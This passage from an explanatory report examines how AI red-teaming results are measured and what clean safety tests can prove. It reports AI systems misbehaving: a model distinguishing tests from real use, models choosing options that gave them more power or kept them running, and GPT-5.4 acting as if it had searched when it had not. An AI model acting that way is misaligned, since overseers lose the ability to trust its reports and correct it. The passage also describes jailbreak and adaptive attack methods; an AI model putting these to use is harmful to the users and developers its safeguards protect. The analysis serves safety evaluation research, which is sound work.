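| Fixed attacks that the filters missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The share of fixed attacks that the filters missed fell by almost 99%, while successful extraction from Opus 5 in real traffic fell by 56%. A developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated how well Opus 5 was protected in real traffic. Anvil could still extract the reasoning, though it needed about three times as many requests.

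Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements to its safeguards during the same period, so the fall in real extraction was not necessarily due to the work with Anvil. Some attackers may also have given up or moved to another model, and the remaining attempts might have been easier or harder to stop. A fall to 0% also means little if we don't know how many attempts people made.

Randomly splitting traffic between the old and new filters would have separated the effect of the filters from these other changes, but it would have left some traffic with weaker protection. Without that comparison, the results show only that Anvil's measurements and real attacks moved in the same direction on one kind of failure.

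For Anvil's adaptive measurements, Anthropic prepared 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked. These sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the filter versions in the same order. But because they use known strategies, they are better suited to comparing filters than to discovering new ways around them.

### Combining people and automated attackers

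One reply to these criticisms is that automated and human testing complement each other, and Anvil's results support this. In the tests of hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. After about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The most severe leaks found by Anvil and the human experts were similar, so Anvil's main advantage was finding more leaks with fewer requests.

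People found 18 strategies that Anvil had not used. Researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, so they could add these 18 and let it develop them. When Anvil and people used the same strategy, Anvil usually got better results, so this might produce more severe jailbreaks than either found alone. Anthropic hasn't reported testing this.

Outside testers have also found problems that led to larger changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by US and UK government red-teamers. They found prompt-injection weaknesses in early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which the company patched. They also developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods, and the company fundamentally changed its safeguards instead of just patching that one attack.

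Majumdar and colleagues accept that automation could do much of what developers now call red-teaming, but they object to stopping there. Adding more human attackers doesn't fully answer this objection. Participants in Anthropic's biosafety bounties had the same eight questions as Anvil, so they could find new strategies but were not looking for new kinds of harm. To find those, a developer would have to give some people a different job, such as examining how staff use the model's answers or who can switch off its filters.

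## What does a test with no failures prove?

A repaired model that shows no failures on 520 new attack prompts may still fail sometimes. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. A test with no failures can rule out only failure rates high enough that the test would probably have found a failure.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

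(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower.

AdvBench, the public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the model then has a million conversations a day, and they resemble the test prompts, the bound allows up to 5,700 failures a day. Lowering it to one a day would take 3 million trials without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rates this low still matter, because a failure with a one-in-a-million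 chance will happen about once a day if the model gets a million queries a day.

### How much a clean test should change a developer's mind

Kaur compares two possible failure rates, an unsafe one, pᵤ, and an acceptable one, pₛ. A clean run has a probability of (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ at the unsafe rate and (1 − pₛ)ⁿ at the acceptable rate. Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = ( (1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ) )ⁿ

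The developer updates the odds that the model is unsafe by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the developer hopes a repair has halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts would produce no failures 59.4% of the time at the old rate and 77.1% of the time at the new one. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a result with no failures lowers the probability that the repair did nothing only from 50% to 44%.

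Clean tests are much more informative about common failures. When the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 520 reduce them to about a fourteenth. The number of prompts needed to reach a ratio of τ is roughly

n ≈ log(1/τ) / (pᵤ − pₛ)

The table gives Kaur's figures for an acceptable rate that is half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe rate | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
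|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that limit, a clean test cannot even halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%, so the developer would need other evidence. Nobody knows which kinds of catastrophic failure, if any, are that rare.

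### When one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run

If exactly one of the n prompts causes a failure, the likelihood ratio becomes

(pᵤ / pₛ) × ( (1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ) )ⁿ⁻¹

If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, then exactly one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a run with no failures divides them by only 1.3.

At higher rates the order reverses. In 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three. A single failure is fewer than either would normally produce, so it favors the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.15. A clean run favors it more strongly, with a ratio of 0.07. For a test of this size, one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when the unsafe rate is 0.133%.

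These ratios describe only how often the model fails, not whether it can ever give out working instructions for a weapon. One confirmed failure shows that it can, but a developer can't rule it out with any number of prompts that produce no failures.

### An attacker that breaks every model

Kaur's formula also works for an attacker that adapts to the model. In that case, q₁, the attacker's chance of breaking an unsafe model, replaces pᵤ, and q₀, its chance of breaking an acceptable one, replaces pₛ. Kaur invented the success rates below to show how much the difference between q₁ and q₀ matters.

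| Breaks an unsafe model | Breaks an acceptable model | Ratio after one unsuccessful attack | Ratio after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, one unsuccessful attack is about as strong evidence that the model is safe as 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. In the last row, the attacker fails 10% of the time whichever model it faces, so neither its failure nor its success is evidence about whether the model is safe.

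All three attackers have a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so a developer who knows only that number cannot tell which row applies. To measure q₁, the developer has to try the attacker on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this. Estimating q₀ is harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

A trial here means a whole attack. An expert who sends 100 prompts, revising each after reading the previous reply, has completed one trial. Counting those prompts as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

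### Prompts that repeat each other

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but AdvBench contains many versions of the same request. *HarmBench* (2024) counts only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that, at a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% of the prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

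If a model always responded the same way to every version of a behaviour, a clean run on AdvBench would amount to 58 trials. The upper bound would then be about 5%, not 0.57%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and a standard approximation is

effective number of trials = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)·ρ )

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. AdvBench has about nine prompts per behaviour. With a correlation of only 0.1, its 520 prompts are worth about 290, which raises the bound to about 1%.

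Other test sets have less repetition. Removing near-duplicates reduced the 200 harmful queries in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, to an effective sample of 162. Treating all 200 as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of only 1.11.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the rate per response.

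### Prompts unlike real use

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries. On one measure of shared wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real ones. This difference is a weakness if the developer wants to predict failures in ordinary use. It may not matter if the benchmark prompts resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

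OpenAI has tried testing with real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred and compared that with how often it occurred after release.

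They also tried to predict the changes from prompts that had made earlier models fail, the kind of test set that red-teaming tends to produce. Among harmful-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The old failures did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would. But the simulation predicted the size of each rate no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

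Representative conversations also make it harder for a model to distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe models' ability to do this as a growing problem for pre-release testing. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

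Even so, the simulation could miss rare failures. The researchers assumed their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, they could be confident of detecting only those with a rate above 29 in a million. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

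Even when the simulation finds a failure, the predicted rate can be wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often after release as the researchers had predicted, mainly because their simulated environment differed from the real one.

### Why a repaired test set stops working

Ten tricks work on a shop's assistant, and the red team's 200 test prompts cover four of them. The shop trains the assistant on its failures until it passes all 200. Six tricks still work, but the assistant would now pass the test whether six remained or none. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no longer evidence about the other six tricks. The test can still show whether a later update has undone the four repairs.

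A test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose among repairs, even if they never train on it. Suppose the shop tries five repairs and none of them works, so the failure rate stays at 1%. Each repaired assistant has a 37% chance of passing a 100-prompt test. If their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes, and the shop would probably choose that one. It would then need new prompts to test its choice.

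Public test sets can also end up in training data by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 percentage points.

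Young suggests that some filters had been trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may simply have been harder. Comparing the filters on new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would help separate the two explanations.

Kaur recommends that independent organisations keep test sets under controlled access. A developer can do something similar with its own held-out prompts, replacing them after each test that leads to a change.

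### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Prompts that pass a test can still differ in risk. One might cause a failure once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, but both would probably pass if tried once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of causing a failure its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

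1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. They convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They rank the prompts and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the top score and one in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. They fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a·score + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that reach a given score.
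5. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel distribution, which makes this line roughly straight. The theory also allows two other patterns, so Jones and colleagues had to check whether the line fitted real prompts.

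Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
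| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The developer would have tested only the first 1,000 prompts and probably seen no failures. They could still forecast that at least one of a million users would send a prompt that makes the model fail about one time in 18.

The worst prompt isn't the only concern. The chance of at least one failure across all n prompts, with one response to each, is

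1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, this comes to 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses, but it leaves out every other harmful reply.

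The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability of any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

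Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line depends on only ten prompts, and a different sample can change its slope. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

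The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers forecast the probability that the worst set would make the same model choose an option that gave it more power or kept it running. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

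The largest deployment in these experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the test. A model with a million conversations a day has 365 million a year, so a forecast for a year of use from 1,000 test prompts would have to extrapolate several hundred times further than the range these experiments covered.

#### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Sampling thousands of responses to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often. They then weight each harmful response by

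probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the modified one to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

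They also used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easier test than Jones and colleagues', because the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first and, with a random split, would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

Another method works without access to the model's parameters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming finds severe failures but doesn't show how likely they are. Their algorithm searches in stages and records the probability of each. If three stages each keep the worst 10% of prompts, and 40% of the prompts left after the last stage cause a severe failure, the overall probability of a severe failure is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%.

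The experiments tested for excessively long and repetitive answers, not harmful ones. The prompts were sequences of tokens drawn by a mathematical rule, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often users would see a failure.

#### Where an adaptive attacker breaks the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Their forecast estimates how bad the worst prompt is likely to be when people draw more prompts from that source. It does not apply to an attacker who reads the model's replies and revises each prompt, because those prompts come from a different source. In the example above, a million ordinary prompts would include one that works 5.4% of the time, but after a few hundred attempts an attacker might find one that works 90% of the time.

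Rewording a request can greatly change the risk, even when the new wording doesn't try to disguise it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model. The most effective rewording had a 19% chance. A test of the original wording therefore doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who tries a few versions and keeps the best.

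In the tests of Gemini 2.5 described earlier, replayed attacks succeeded 18% of the time, and adapted ones succeeded almost 95% of the time in one scenario. Testers could not have predicted the second figure by replaying more attacks, because the attack that produced it did not exist until someone searched for it.

Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast from real traffic during deployment. This would help when users' prompts change gradually, but it would help less against an attacker who develops a prompt on a few accounts and needs it to work only once.
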